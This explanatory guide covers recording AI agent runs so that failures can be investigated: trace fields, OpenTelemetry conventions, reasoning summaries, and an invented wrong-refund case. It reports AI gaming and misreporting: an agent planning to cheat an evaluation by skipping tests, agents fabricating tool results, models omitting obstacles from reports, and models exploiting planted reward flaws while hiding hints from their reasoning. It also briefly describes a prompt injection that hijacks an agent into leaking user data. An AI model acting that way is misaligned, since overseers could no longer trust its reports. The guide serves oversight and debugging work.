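# Logging an AI agent's reasoning to find out why it failed

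## Agents, traces and the people who read them after a failure

An AI agent is a language model and the surrounding software that together carry out a task by calling tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write software and pay out money. A company that uses an agent in its business is the deployer. The model usually comes from another company, the model provider, which trains it and sells access to it. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the request to the end. When an agent does something wrong, someone at the deployer has to find out why, and most of the evidence is in the record of the run.

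With conventional software, a developer can usually trace a fault to the code that produced it. This is harder with agents. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) note in *Watson*, a study of how to recover an agent's reasoning, that an agent's choices come from a model whose workings developers can't read like code and whose output can vary on the same input. A useful record therefore has to include the model's inputs and outputs, as well as which programs ran.

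### How an agent works

A language model can only produce text, and as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives the arguments, such as an order number or an amount. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), carries out the call and passes the result back. OpenAI's *function calling* guide includes examples of tools that only look things up, such as fetching the weather or reading a customer's account details, and of tools that have consequences, such as issuing refunds for lost orders.

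An agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools it may call, and the model replies with a tool call. The scaffold runs the matching code, then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages and the tool's output, labelled with the identifier of the call that produced it. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of calling another tool. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic explains that one request may then trigger several searches before any response reaches the deployer's code, so the deployer learns of those steps only from what the provider lists in its response.

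A model's context is everything it has to read at a given step: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool results. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall details less accurately as the context gets longer, so a scaffold may replace a long history with a summary or delete old tool results. Anthropic warns that aggressive trimming can discard a detail that turns out to matter later. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a document the model fetched at step 3 was still in its context at step 20. The context also includes a description of each tool and whatever the tool returns, but not the tool's code.

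A model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. This reasoning text, or chain of thought, can show what an agent is planning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought openly stated its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. But some models write no such text, and some providers return only a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Rombaut and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model's explanation left out a hint that had changed its answer.

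A fault can lie in the scaffold as easily as in the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold does not pass on all the error messages from the terminal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. Investigating an agent's failure likewise means investigating both together.

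### An invented case: a wrong refund

In this invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle return requests. The agent can read orders, search company policies, write to a human approver and call a refund tool.

1. A customer asks for a refund of €1,840 for a laptop that arrived 24 days ago.
2. The agent reads the order.
3. The agent searches the policy store and gets version 7 of the returns policy, which allows 30 days for all goods. Version 8, which allows 14 days for electronics, is in force.
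4. The agent reasons that the return is in time.
5. The agent calls the refund tool, which refuses, because sums over €200 need human approval.
6. The agent writes to the approver that the return is within the window.
7. The approver accepts after 11 seconds.
8. The refund tool pays.
9. The agent closes the ticket.

Accounting finds the error nine days later.

### Logs, traces and audit trails

Most software already keeps an application log. OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies common tools for recording what software does, defines a log in its *Observability primer* as a timestamped message that need not belong to any particular user request. In the invented refund case, the order database might log one line for the lookup in step 2, among thousands of other lookups, and the payment system might log one line for step 8. Someone would have to compare times and amounts to connect the two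 lines.

A trace is the linked record of all steps of one run, in order, with inputs, outputs and metadata. OpenTelemetry builds traces from spans, each of which records the name, times and other details of a single operation. A root span covers the whole request, and the spans beneath it cover the steps. Engineers developed the method for requests that pass through many services, so the sample details in OpenTelemetry's primer include a URL path, a server port and a status code. Those details don't record what a model read or wrote, so records of agents have to include more. UiPath, which sells automation software, says in its documentation, *Agent traces*, that a trace includes the steps taken, the data processed, the decisions made and the results. Researchers also use "transcript" and "trajectory" for much the same record.

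An audit trail is a record that an organisation keeps as proof. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a glossary of security terms, and one definition in its *audit trail* entry describes a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" from beginning to result. Its *audit log* entry includes the phrase "documentary evidence of specific events". A trace may hold the same data as an audit trail, but it need not be as complete or as hard to alter. A developer hunting a bug can work with a system that keeps one run in ten, or with a table that an administrator can edit, but neither is enough for someone who must show a regulator what happened in one particular run.

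UiPath recommends its traces for both debugging and audits, which is sensible as long as the store gives them the stricter protection that audits need. That protection is still rare. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed approaches to agent records and found only two that made later tampering detectable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nonetheless includes tamper evidence in its principle of auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during the run and afterwards.

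### Why an error log misses many agent failures

An error log records failed calls, so it can miss the many agent failures in which every call succeeds or appears to. This problem is older than agents. OpenTelemetry describes a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put black shoes in the basket when the customer clicks on them. With an agent, though, the wrong result enters the context as text, and the model then builds on it.

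*SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) reports a small experiment showing that a failed query may give little sign of failure. Ye and Dang sent four queries to one endpoint of a vendor's API, the interface other programs use to reach a service, and filtered the records by job seniority and company size. With the vendor's own spellings, the query returned 28,417 records. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of the vendor's "vp", it returned none. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as when they left out the size filter, which suggests that the server had ignored it. All four responses had a success status code and no error field. An agent that gets zero records therefore cannot tell whether no such people exist or the server didn't understand the word.

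*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools for scientific work, offers a definition that fits such cases. A failure is silent when the call appears successful, the information it returns is inadequate for the task, and nothing adequately discloses this to the agent or the user. The audit uses the term "silent amplification" for when the agent then takes a partial result for the whole, turning a fairly harmless limitation of the tool into a serious error.

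How often agents accept bad results depends on the setting. In the tests of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents whose tools had failed recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and in 6% to 26% of the affected runs they confidently asserted a specific result that they had never obtained. The agents fabricated results when they first accepted the faulty data, before any retry, so a developer who searches the traces for repeated calls or other signs of trouble will miss these runs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that had received a warning about a suspect result still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%.

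People catch many of the failures that automated checks miss. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent system in daily use that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People found roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, while the tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu judged the most dangerous kind to be the one in which the model turned an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. This is one independent researcher's account of a single system, and the percentage will not carry over to others, but the general pattern is plausible.

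Comparing what the agent says it did with what happened catches some of these failures. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the hypothetical refund case, this comparison would have found nothing wrong, since the agent reported a refund and the customer received one. An error log of that run would contain at most one entry, for the refusal in step 5, and the tool was working correctly when it refused.

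### Root-cause analysis and remediation

Once someone notices a failure, investigators usually start by looking for the failing step, which is the step in the run to which they attribute the failure under a stated definition. This step can come some way before the visible damage. Rombaut and colleagues observe that early mistakes may surface only much later, and that ordinary operational records can show where and when something failed but give little insight into why.

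Root-cause analysis explains why a failure happened by searching for the causes whose removal would prevent its return. Ezell and colleagues borrow the practice from aviation, healthcare and industry, where investigators examine the conditions that made the last mistake likely as well as the mistake itself. A widely used aviation scheme, for instance, starts with the unsafe act, then considers its preconditions, the supervision and the organisation as a whole. Their example for agents is a prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page hijacks an agent and makes it send a user's private data to a stranger. One cause is the malicious page, and another is that the developers did not have the system clean its inputs properly. Developers could block such pages or improve the cleaning, and either repair would still be useful if they had already made the other.

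Remediation means repairing the harm, removing the causes and checking that the failure does not return. It gets far less public attention than recording. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, recovery from a wrong action in 2, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. The counts show that a newcomer will find much more guidance on monitoring than on remediation, but they are weak evidence of actual practice, because the sample was not random and companies may have repair procedures that they never publish.

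### Three readers and their questions

Nian and colleagues imagine a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing information it should not have disclosed. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible, and they judge that for most deployed systems no one could answer with confidence. In an organization that deploys agents, people in different jobs tend to handle these questions.

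The developer wants to know which component caused the failure. It may have been the model, the scaffold, a tool, or the data behind the tool, and each needs a different repair. To find out, they need the exact inputs and outputs of a step, any exceptions, and the state of the systems around the agent at the time.

A compliance officer checks that the deployer follows laws, contracts and its own rules, and can prove it. After a failure, the officer needs to know which rule was broken and whether the record proves it. Nian and colleagues show why proving it is difficult. If a rule says that a certain tool requires prior approval, a check of the record can find that the rule was kept, that it was violated, or that the question is undecidable. It will be undecidable if the record has no field for approvals, no matter how many events the log contains. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can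 be evidence in a procedure that holds someone to account, but is not itself that procedure.

The domain expert, such as a claims handler, nurse or returns manager, knows the kind of work the agent does and judges whether its decision was right by the standards of that work. Those standards are not always settled. Anthropic advises developers to write test tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. The advice is also useful after a failure, because if two returns managers disagree about a refund, the deployer has to clarify its own policy before it can blame the agent.

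The same run can look different to each of these readers. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally bases its advice on the customer's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests keeps it from reaching that history. A developer reading that trace would find the request limit within minutes. The compliance officer might well find no broken rule, and it would take someone who knows the products to see that the advice was no use to this customer. Giving everyone the full trace may expose sensitive data, but a short summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to dispute a decision. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for separate roles, all tied to the same action identifier and source record.

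## What to record at each step

Separate views for different readers work only if the underlying record contains what each reader needs. The scaffold should save the following ten fields wherever they apply. Each provides the answer to a question that someone is likely to ask after a failure.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the run and the step, with a link to the parent step | Which steps belong to this run, and which step started which? |
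| Start and end times | In what order did things happen, and how long did each take? |
| The context exactly as the model received it | What information did the model have when it chose? |
| Retrieved documents, with version numbers | Did the agent work from the right source? |
| Reasoning text | What did the model write for itself before it acted? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent request, and what came back? |
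| Model version and settings | Which model answered, and under what conditions? |
| Scaffold version | Which code built the context and ran the tools? |
| User and permissions | On whose behalf did the agent act, and with what rights? |
| Approvals, with what the approver saw | Who agreed, and to what? |

To record the context, the scaffold has to save the complete request it sends to the model, including the instructions and tool descriptions. A developer cannot reliably rebuild that request from the customer's message and a prompt template, because the scaffold may have shortened the history before sending it. The developer can check the saved text against the model provider's count of input tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the provider counted 15,000 tokens and the saved text comes to about 9,000, part of the context is missing.

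The model's name needs similar care, because a deployer that saves only the name it requested may not notice when the provider starts to answer with a different version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of naming rules for such records, has separate fields for the model that the scaffold requested and the model that answered, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and sometimes a random seed. Reusing the seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it, so even a complete record won't always let a developer reproduce a step.

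The scaffold should save the permissions that applied at the time, since an administrator may change them before anyone investigates. In the invented refund case, they include the €200 limit. For the approval, the scaffold should record the times of the request and the answer, which show that the approver took 11 seconds. It should also save the text and attachments the approver saw. If the record contains only the word "approved", a compliance officer can't tell whether the approver saw the policy and the delivery date, or just the agent's assurance that the return was within the window.

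### What to report and what to keep for investigators

Many people may see an incident report, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish between the parts of this record that a company should include in the report and the parts it should keep and give to investigators on request. They sort the information into three groups.

| Group | Put in the incident report | Retain for investigators |
|---|---|---|
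| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and identifiers for the model or component |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation; exact model and system version; settings such as temperature and seed, if not sensitive | Documentation of the architecture, training, components, evaluations and safeguards; a change log for each model version, covering training and scaffold; for severe incidents, a secure way to examine the scaffold code or the model |
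| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version, possible actions, connected services, instructions and access requirements, and the user data it collects | What the agent tried to do with the tool and what came back; the instructions it had; how it gained access; what data the tool had for personalisation; the tool's state before, during and after; errors and their causes |

A deployer can't supply all of this. The retailer in the refund case could report the model's version and the changes to its own scaffold, but only the model provider knows how it trained the model. For tools with public documentation, Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports link to an archived copy from the time of the incident, since the live page may have changed.

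Their activity logs cover the scaffold as well as the model. A scaffold may contain filters, code that parses the model's output, or a second model that checks the first, and each has its own inputs and outputs. Without separate logs for these components, an investigator might blame the model for ignoring a sentence that a filter had removed. Ezell and colleagues also match each item to the kinds of cause it can help to identify. The reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and the metadata in the activity logs can help to identify every kind, so timestamps and identifiers should be saved as carefully as the reasoning.

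The tool's state is the item deployers are most likely to miss, because the agent's record often leaves it out. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example. They also note that an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. In the invented refund case, the relevant state is which version of the returns policy was in force.

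### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Ezell and colleagues advise companies to store complete inputs and outputs by default. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI leave them out by default. The conventions define field names and meanings so that one product can read another's records, and they describe how to arrange a run as nested spans.

A run appears as a span named `invoke_agent`. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a trace from Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor, has this span at the top. Beneath it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The first part of the invented refund run would look like this:

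```
invoke_agent returns_agent
    chat            the model asks for the order
    execute_tool    read_order
    chat            the model asks for the returns policy
    execute_tool    search_policy
    chat            the model asks for the refund
    execute_tool    pay_refund (refused: needs approval)
```

Each field on these spans has a requirement level. For a model call, the operation name and provider name are required, and the requested model and conversation identifier are required when available. The model that answered, the temperature, the token counts and the reason the model stopped are recommended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also requires the agent's name and version when available, and the version field is a natural place for the scaffold version.

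In OpenTelemetry, the fields for readable content are "opt-in", so they stay empty until someone switches them on. They cover the instructions, the messages to and from the model, the tool descriptions, the arguments and results of tool calls, the search queries and the retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that this content is often large and sensitive, and that a company may want to give different people access to operational data and to user data. The caution makes sense because engineers across a company may use the same monitoring system. But if a deployer never changes the default, its logs will show when the agent acted and contain almost nothing that explains why.

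OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content:

- record none of it, which is the default;
- put it on the spans, which suits test environments and stores that comply with privacy rules;
- keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the span.

It recommends the separate store for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the store can have its own access controls. This option also comes closest to what Ezell and colleagues want, since it keeps the full content without showing it to everyone who reads the spans. But the method is unfinished. The text contains a to-do note about agreeing on a common format for the references, so for now two products may link spans to content differently.

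In OpenTelemetry's Python code, a message consists of parts, and reasoning is a part of type "reasoning", separate from ordinary text. A deployer who leaves message content off therefore loses the reasoning too. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists a field for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, so a trace without content can still show that the model produced, for example, 50 tokens of reasoning, but not the text itself.

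The same list has no field for the user the agent acted for, the agent's permissions or human approvals. A retrieved document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the list does not require a version number. These missing fields are the ones a compliance officer most needs, but a deployer has to add them itself, and other products may not recognise the names it chooses.

The standard is also far from settled. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and had not been officially released by 21 August. Wang, who writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports such traces, recommends adopting the conventions while tracking versions.

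Field names change, so saving the version of the OpenTelemetry conventions with each trace helps investigators avoid confusion. For example, OpenTelemetry renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and removed the old fields for prompts and completions. It also tells the makers of existing recording software not to switch to the new names until a user asks for them, so two services in one company may use different names for the same thing. A search under the new name will then miss traces that use the old one.

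### What products record by default

Products that follow the conventions generally log only basic details by default and leave the deployer to turn on detailed logging. OpenTelemetry's software for recording calls to OpenAI models produces spans and measurements once installed, but the developer must explicitly enable the capture of prompts and completions, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026). The Copilot traces similarly include the model, the token counts and the reason the model stopped, but they show messages and tool calls only when someone has configured the application to record content.

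A deployer can't switch on detailed logging afterwards for a run that has already ended.

Even a detailed log can omit an image that the model received. Datadog, a monitoring service, displays an image only if the span contains the image data. If the span contains a web address instead, Datadog stores the address as text and never fetches the picture. If a customer sent a link to a photo of a damaged laptop and the photo later disappeared, the trace would show that the model received an image, but nobody could check what was in it.

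A tool call can also be missing from the log. Wang warns that spans appear only if the agent's software produces them, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic recording doesn't cover. A retailer that wrote its own refund tool should check that the tool produces a span, because every investigator will look for the payment.

### The record of step 3

A full record of the policy search in the invented refund case could look like this. The last column gives each field's status in OpenTelemetry's conventions.

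| Field | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | run 7f3a, under `invoke_agent returns_agent` | Part of every span |
| Start and duration | 10:42:07, 0.2 seconds | Part of every span |
| Operation | `execute_tool` | Required |
| Tool and call identifier | `search_policy`, call 3 | Recommended |
| Arguments | "return window laptop" | Opt-in |
| Text returned | "Customers may return all goods within 30 days of delivery." | Opt-in |
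| Document and relevance score | returns-policy, 0.94 | Opt-in |
| Version of the document | 7 | No field |
| Version in force at the time | 8 | No field |
| Account and rights | returns agent, may read all policies | No field |

At the default settings, an investigator would learn that a policy search ran for 0.2 seconds and reported no error. With content logging switched on, they could also read the 30-day rule, but they would still find nothing wrong in the trace. The laptop had arrived 24 days earlier, so the agent's reasoning would look sound and every later step would follow from it.

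Nine days after the refund, the investigator might then open the returns policy in the document store and find a limit of 14 days for electronics. The investigator would see the mismatch but not its cause. The company might have shortened the limit after the refund, so that the agent was right at the time. Or the search might have returned an old version, or another country's policy with the same title. If the scaffold had saved only the document's identifier and not its text, the investigator might conclude that the model had read "14 days" and ignored it, and waste a week rewriting the agent's instructions.

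The two version numbers rule out these other explanations. The agent received version 7 while version 8 was in force, so the error came from what the policy store made available to the search. If a store has no version numbers, the scaffold can save the retrieval time and a hash of the text, which is a short code that changes whenever the text does. Someone can then compare the hash with those of earlier versions, if the company has kept them.

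### How much data this produces

Full records are large mainly because each model call repeats most of the previous call's text. A run with 8 model calls of 15,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, produces 8 × 15,000 × 4 = 480,000 bytes, or 480 KB. At 100,000 runs a day, that is 48 GB a day, or about 17.5 TB a year, not counting images or search indexes.

**Full capture** keeps all the content, so a developer can open any step and see exactly what the model received. Nobody has to guess in advance which run or sentence will matter. The drawback is a large store of customers' data. OpenTelemetry also warns that long messages may exceed the size a monitoring system accepts for a single field, which is another reason to keep the content in a separate store.

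**Storing repeated text once** saves most of the space without losing any evidence. Suppose the context grows by 2,000 tokens per call, from 8,000 in the first call to 22,000 in the eighth. The average is still 15,000 tokens, but the run contains only 22,000 tokens of unrepeated context, or 88 KB, so the daily volume falls from 48 GB to 8.8 GB. If 6,000 of those tokens are instructions and tool descriptions identical in every run, keeping one copy per version reduces the daily volume to 6.4 GB, plus a small amount for references.

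For each call, the scaffold must then save an ordered list of the pieces it sent. If it saves only the new messages and assumes the older ones were still there, the record will be wrong once the scaffold trims the history. Shared copies also make deletion harder, because removing a text from one run may remove it from others.

**Sampling** keeps a random share of runs. Keeping one run in ten, with no other savings, produces 4.8 GB of logs a day. If a fault affects 50 runs, the sample has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. The chance that it includes a particular run is only 10%.

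A system that decides at the start of a run whether to record it can't pick out the runs that will go wrong. The fields OpenTelemetry recommends making available for this decision include the operation, the provider and the model, none of which shows whether a refund will be correct. Deciding at the end makes it possible to keep runs that produced an error, but the invented refund run appeared to succeed. OpenTelemetry also allows a deployer to add code that uploads the content of every call regardless of sampling, so the deployer can keep less performance data without losing the evidence.

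**Keeping full records only for risky actions** uses storage where the damage could be greatest. Ezell and colleagues make the related suggestion of storing logs for longer when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or views weapon-related content. If 5% of runs involve a refund above €200, full records of those runs alone take 2.4 GB a day. But in the invented case, the agent makes its mistake in step 3 and doesn't try to pay until step 5, so the scaffold would have to hold the whole run in temporary storage and decide at the end whether to keep it.

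This method also misses harm from doing nothing. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund never calls the refund tool, so its run would look harmless and the deployer would discard the details. For an agent that decides about people's money, it is better to keep the content of every run and store repeated text once. The sensitivity of the data is harder to deal with than its volume, which at a few gigabytes a day is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

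### Broken links between sub-agents

A record of every step is of little use if nobody can tell which steps belong together. This becomes a problem when an agent hands part of its task to another agent. For example, the retailer in the invented case might move the policy search to a sub-agent, which finds the policy, compares the dates and replies that the return is in time.

To keep both agents in one trace, the main agent's software has to send two identifiers with its request, one for the trace and one for the span that made the call. The sub-agent's software then attaches its spans beneath that span. The conventions describe how to do this for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, but Wang warns that not every MCP implementation follows them yet.

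If any program along the way drops the identifiers, the sub-agent starts a new trace. The main trace then contains only a single successful call and the answer "the return is in time". The search, the document and its version number are in another trace under an unrelated identifier, and an investigator who reads the main trace has no sign that the other trace exists. Matching the two by time is unreliable because at 100,000 runs a day, more than one run starts every second on average.

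Recording a shared conversation identifier or order number on every span gives investigators a second way to connect them. OpenTelemetry lets developers add the conversation identifier to spans that lack it. A deployer can also look for broken links before a failure. If a sub-agent receives work only from other agents, no trace should begin with that sub-agent. Any trace that does points to a place where the identifiers were lost.

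Sub-agents that run at another company are harder to follow. OpenTelemetry uses one kind of span for an agent inside the deployer's own program and another for a remote agent service. The span for a remote agent records the call from the outside, so the agent's internal steps appear only if the other company records and shares them.

Parent links also don't capture every connection. For example, one sub-agent's output may become another's input even though neither called the other. Datadog lets developers mark such a connection with a span link, which it draws as a line in a diagram of the run, but only when both spans are in the same trace.

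## What the model's written reasoning can and cannot show

The deployer has less control over the reasoning text than over any of the other nine fields in a good record. The model provider decides whether to return it and in what form. Even the complete text may leave out something that influenced the agent. An investigator therefore needs to know how much of the reasoning is in the trace, and then how far to believe it.

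### What model providers return

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers the original reasoning text of the models they host. At most, they return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the original, which only the provider can read. But a deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save everything the model writes. The table below draws on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers OpenAI's own open-weight models.

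| Model | Most that a deployer can read | Default when the model reasons | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary | No readable reasoning | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the response |
| Anthropic's Claude | Summary | An empty field on newer models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Yes |
| Google's Gemini | Summary | No readable reasoning | Yes, with tool calls |
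| Open-weight models such as gpt-oss | Full text | Full text | No |

The providers explain this policy only briefly. Anthropic writes that summaries provide the full benefits of thinking while "preventing misuse". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, gives safety as the reason. OpenAI's current guide also gives distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another, as a reason for removing saved reasoning when a conversation moves to another organisation or to a less capable model. Concern about distillation is probably also a major reason for keeping the text secret. Google gives no reason, although it advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summary carefully.

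Anthropic used to return more of its models' reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary. The newest Claude models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary, so a deployer that moves to a newer model can lose its reasoning logs without seeing an error. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and finding a 600-character signature and no text where he expected the model's reasoning. He adds that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. The ordinary display settings don't return it, so a deployer that needs it would have to negotiate an agreement.

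At Anthropic, a different model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but customers can't check this because they don't have the original. They can use the token count to estimate roughly how much is missing. If a step used 3,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 150, the summary is a twentieth as long as the original.

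Sometimes a summary doesn't arrive even though the deployer asked for one. According to a reply describing OpenAI's internal position in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, o3 sometimes left out the summary, particularly when a request included tools, as agents' requests do. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of the summary settings had begun to return nothing. o3 is an older model, but a daily count of missing summaries takes little work and would reveal a similar fault.

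### What an empty reasoning field means

An investigator who finds no reasoning at a step should not conclude that the model did none. There are at least four explanations:

- the model answered a simple request without reasoning;
- the display setting kept the text back;
- the provider encrypted part of the reasoning for safety reasons;
- the model reasoned, but no summary came back.

The scaffold should save the display setting, the type of each block in the response and the number of reasoning tokens, so that investigators can later tell why a step has no reasoning text. A token count of zero suggests that the model did not reason at that step, while any higher count suggests that it did but the deployer did not receive the text. In Google's newer interface, every reasoning step has an encrypted signature, but Google warns that the summary may be empty because of the settings, too little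 reasoning, or content of a kind that has no text summary.

Text in the field can also mislead because not all of it is reasoning. Several newer Claude models write progress updates between tool calls, which Anthropic describes as notes for the person watching the agent. In one of its examples, the model writes that an expired token is causing a login failure and that it is about to edit a certain file. When summaries are switched on, these notes arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and a developer can't distinguish the two. A setting still in beta returns only the progress updates, so a deployer that uses it knows the text it receives is not reasoning.

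The encrypted copies are worth saving even though the deployer can't read them. The scaffold must send them back unchanged for the model to continue from its earlier reasoning, and a later replay of the run may need them for that too. The provider can decrypt them, so after a serious incident the deployer could at least ask the provider to examine them.

The model's provider may know more about the agent's reasoning than the company that uses the agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the GPT-6 Astra model, describes internal monitoring that covers complete runs, including the chain of thought. It adds that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work that outside customers do with Astra, using a system that parallels the internal one.

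### Asking the agent for a rationale

A deployer that can't get the reasoning can ask for reasons instead. A developer adds a required field to the tool's definition, so that the model has to give a rationale each time it calls the tool. In the invented refund case, the call in step 5 might contain this:

```
pay_refund
    order       48213
    amount      1840.00
    rationale   "Delivered 24 days ago. Policy allows 30 days."
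```

The rationale field gives the deployer the model's own words, attached to the action they concern. The deployer keeps this record whatever the provider later does with its summaries, and an approver can read the rationale before approving a payment.

A model that writes a rationale is writing for a reader, and it may have settled on the action several paragraphs earlier, in reasoning that the deployer never sees. Because the rationale field is compulsory, it will always contain a reason, even when the model had no good one. There is some evidence that models leave awkward facts out of reports on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A report at the end of a task differs somewhat from a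 rationale before an action, but in both the model decides what to tell its reader.

The field is more useful if its contents can be checked. Instead of free text, the refund tool could require the delivery date, the number of days allowed, and the identifier of the search that returned the rule. The scaffold could then compare each value with the trace before paying the refund. This check would catch an agent that made up a rule, but it would not have caught the error in the hypothetical case, because that agent had received a 30-day rule.

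The wording of the request also matters, because Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the visible answer. A model is less likely to refuse to fill in a field that asks for the grounds for a refund than one that asks it to copy out its thoughts.

### Inferring the reasoning from inputs and outputs

Older runs may have neither summaries nor rationales. Rombaut and colleagues designed Watson for agents whose models answer without writing any reasoning. Watson sets up a surrogate agent with the same model and settings, gives it the original agent's input and output, and has it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. Watson repeats this several times and combines the results, on the assumption that recurring steps are more credible than those that appear once. The original agent runs as before and writes nothing extra.

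Rombaut and colleagues tested Watson on multiple-choice questions and real programming faults. They used the reconstructed reasoning to find errors and give the agents corrections, which raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by seven to eight percentage points in each setting. This is good evidence that the reconstructions helped with debugging, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because a hint can improve an answer even when it misdescribes how the agent reached its first one.

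Many different causes can produce the same output. Given the 30-day policy, a delivery 24 days ago and the conclusion "in time", almost any capable model would reconstruct the reasoning as a comparison of 24 with 30. It would write the same thing even if the original agent had approved the refund because its instructions told it to keep customers happy. A reconstruction is therefore a hypothesis about the run, and the trace should label it as one and record when it was written and by which model. Otherwise someone may later mistake it for reasoning the agent produced at the time.

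### Faithfulness and the planted-hint experiments

Even deployers that have the full text face a harder problem, which is that the text may not be faithful. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer or action. Text can be plausible but unfaithful if, for example, it gives sensible steps to the right answer but the model reached that answer in another way.

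Experimenters can't easily identify what caused a model's answer, so they usually introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint evidently influenced it, and faithful written reasoning should mention the hint. The faithfulness score is the percentage of these switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint. If a model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them, its score is 25%.

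Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether models mention the hints they use, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. One was a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and another presented the answer as information the model had obtained without authorisation. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

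In a further experiment, the same researchers trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of their reasoning texts.

Given the 25% figure, a factor's absence from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a factor is equally likely to have influenced the agent or not, and that 25% of real influences appear in the reasoning while factors with no influence never do. If the factor doesn't appear, the chance that it influenced the agent is still (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5), or about 43%. If 95% of real influences appeared, the chance would be about 5%.

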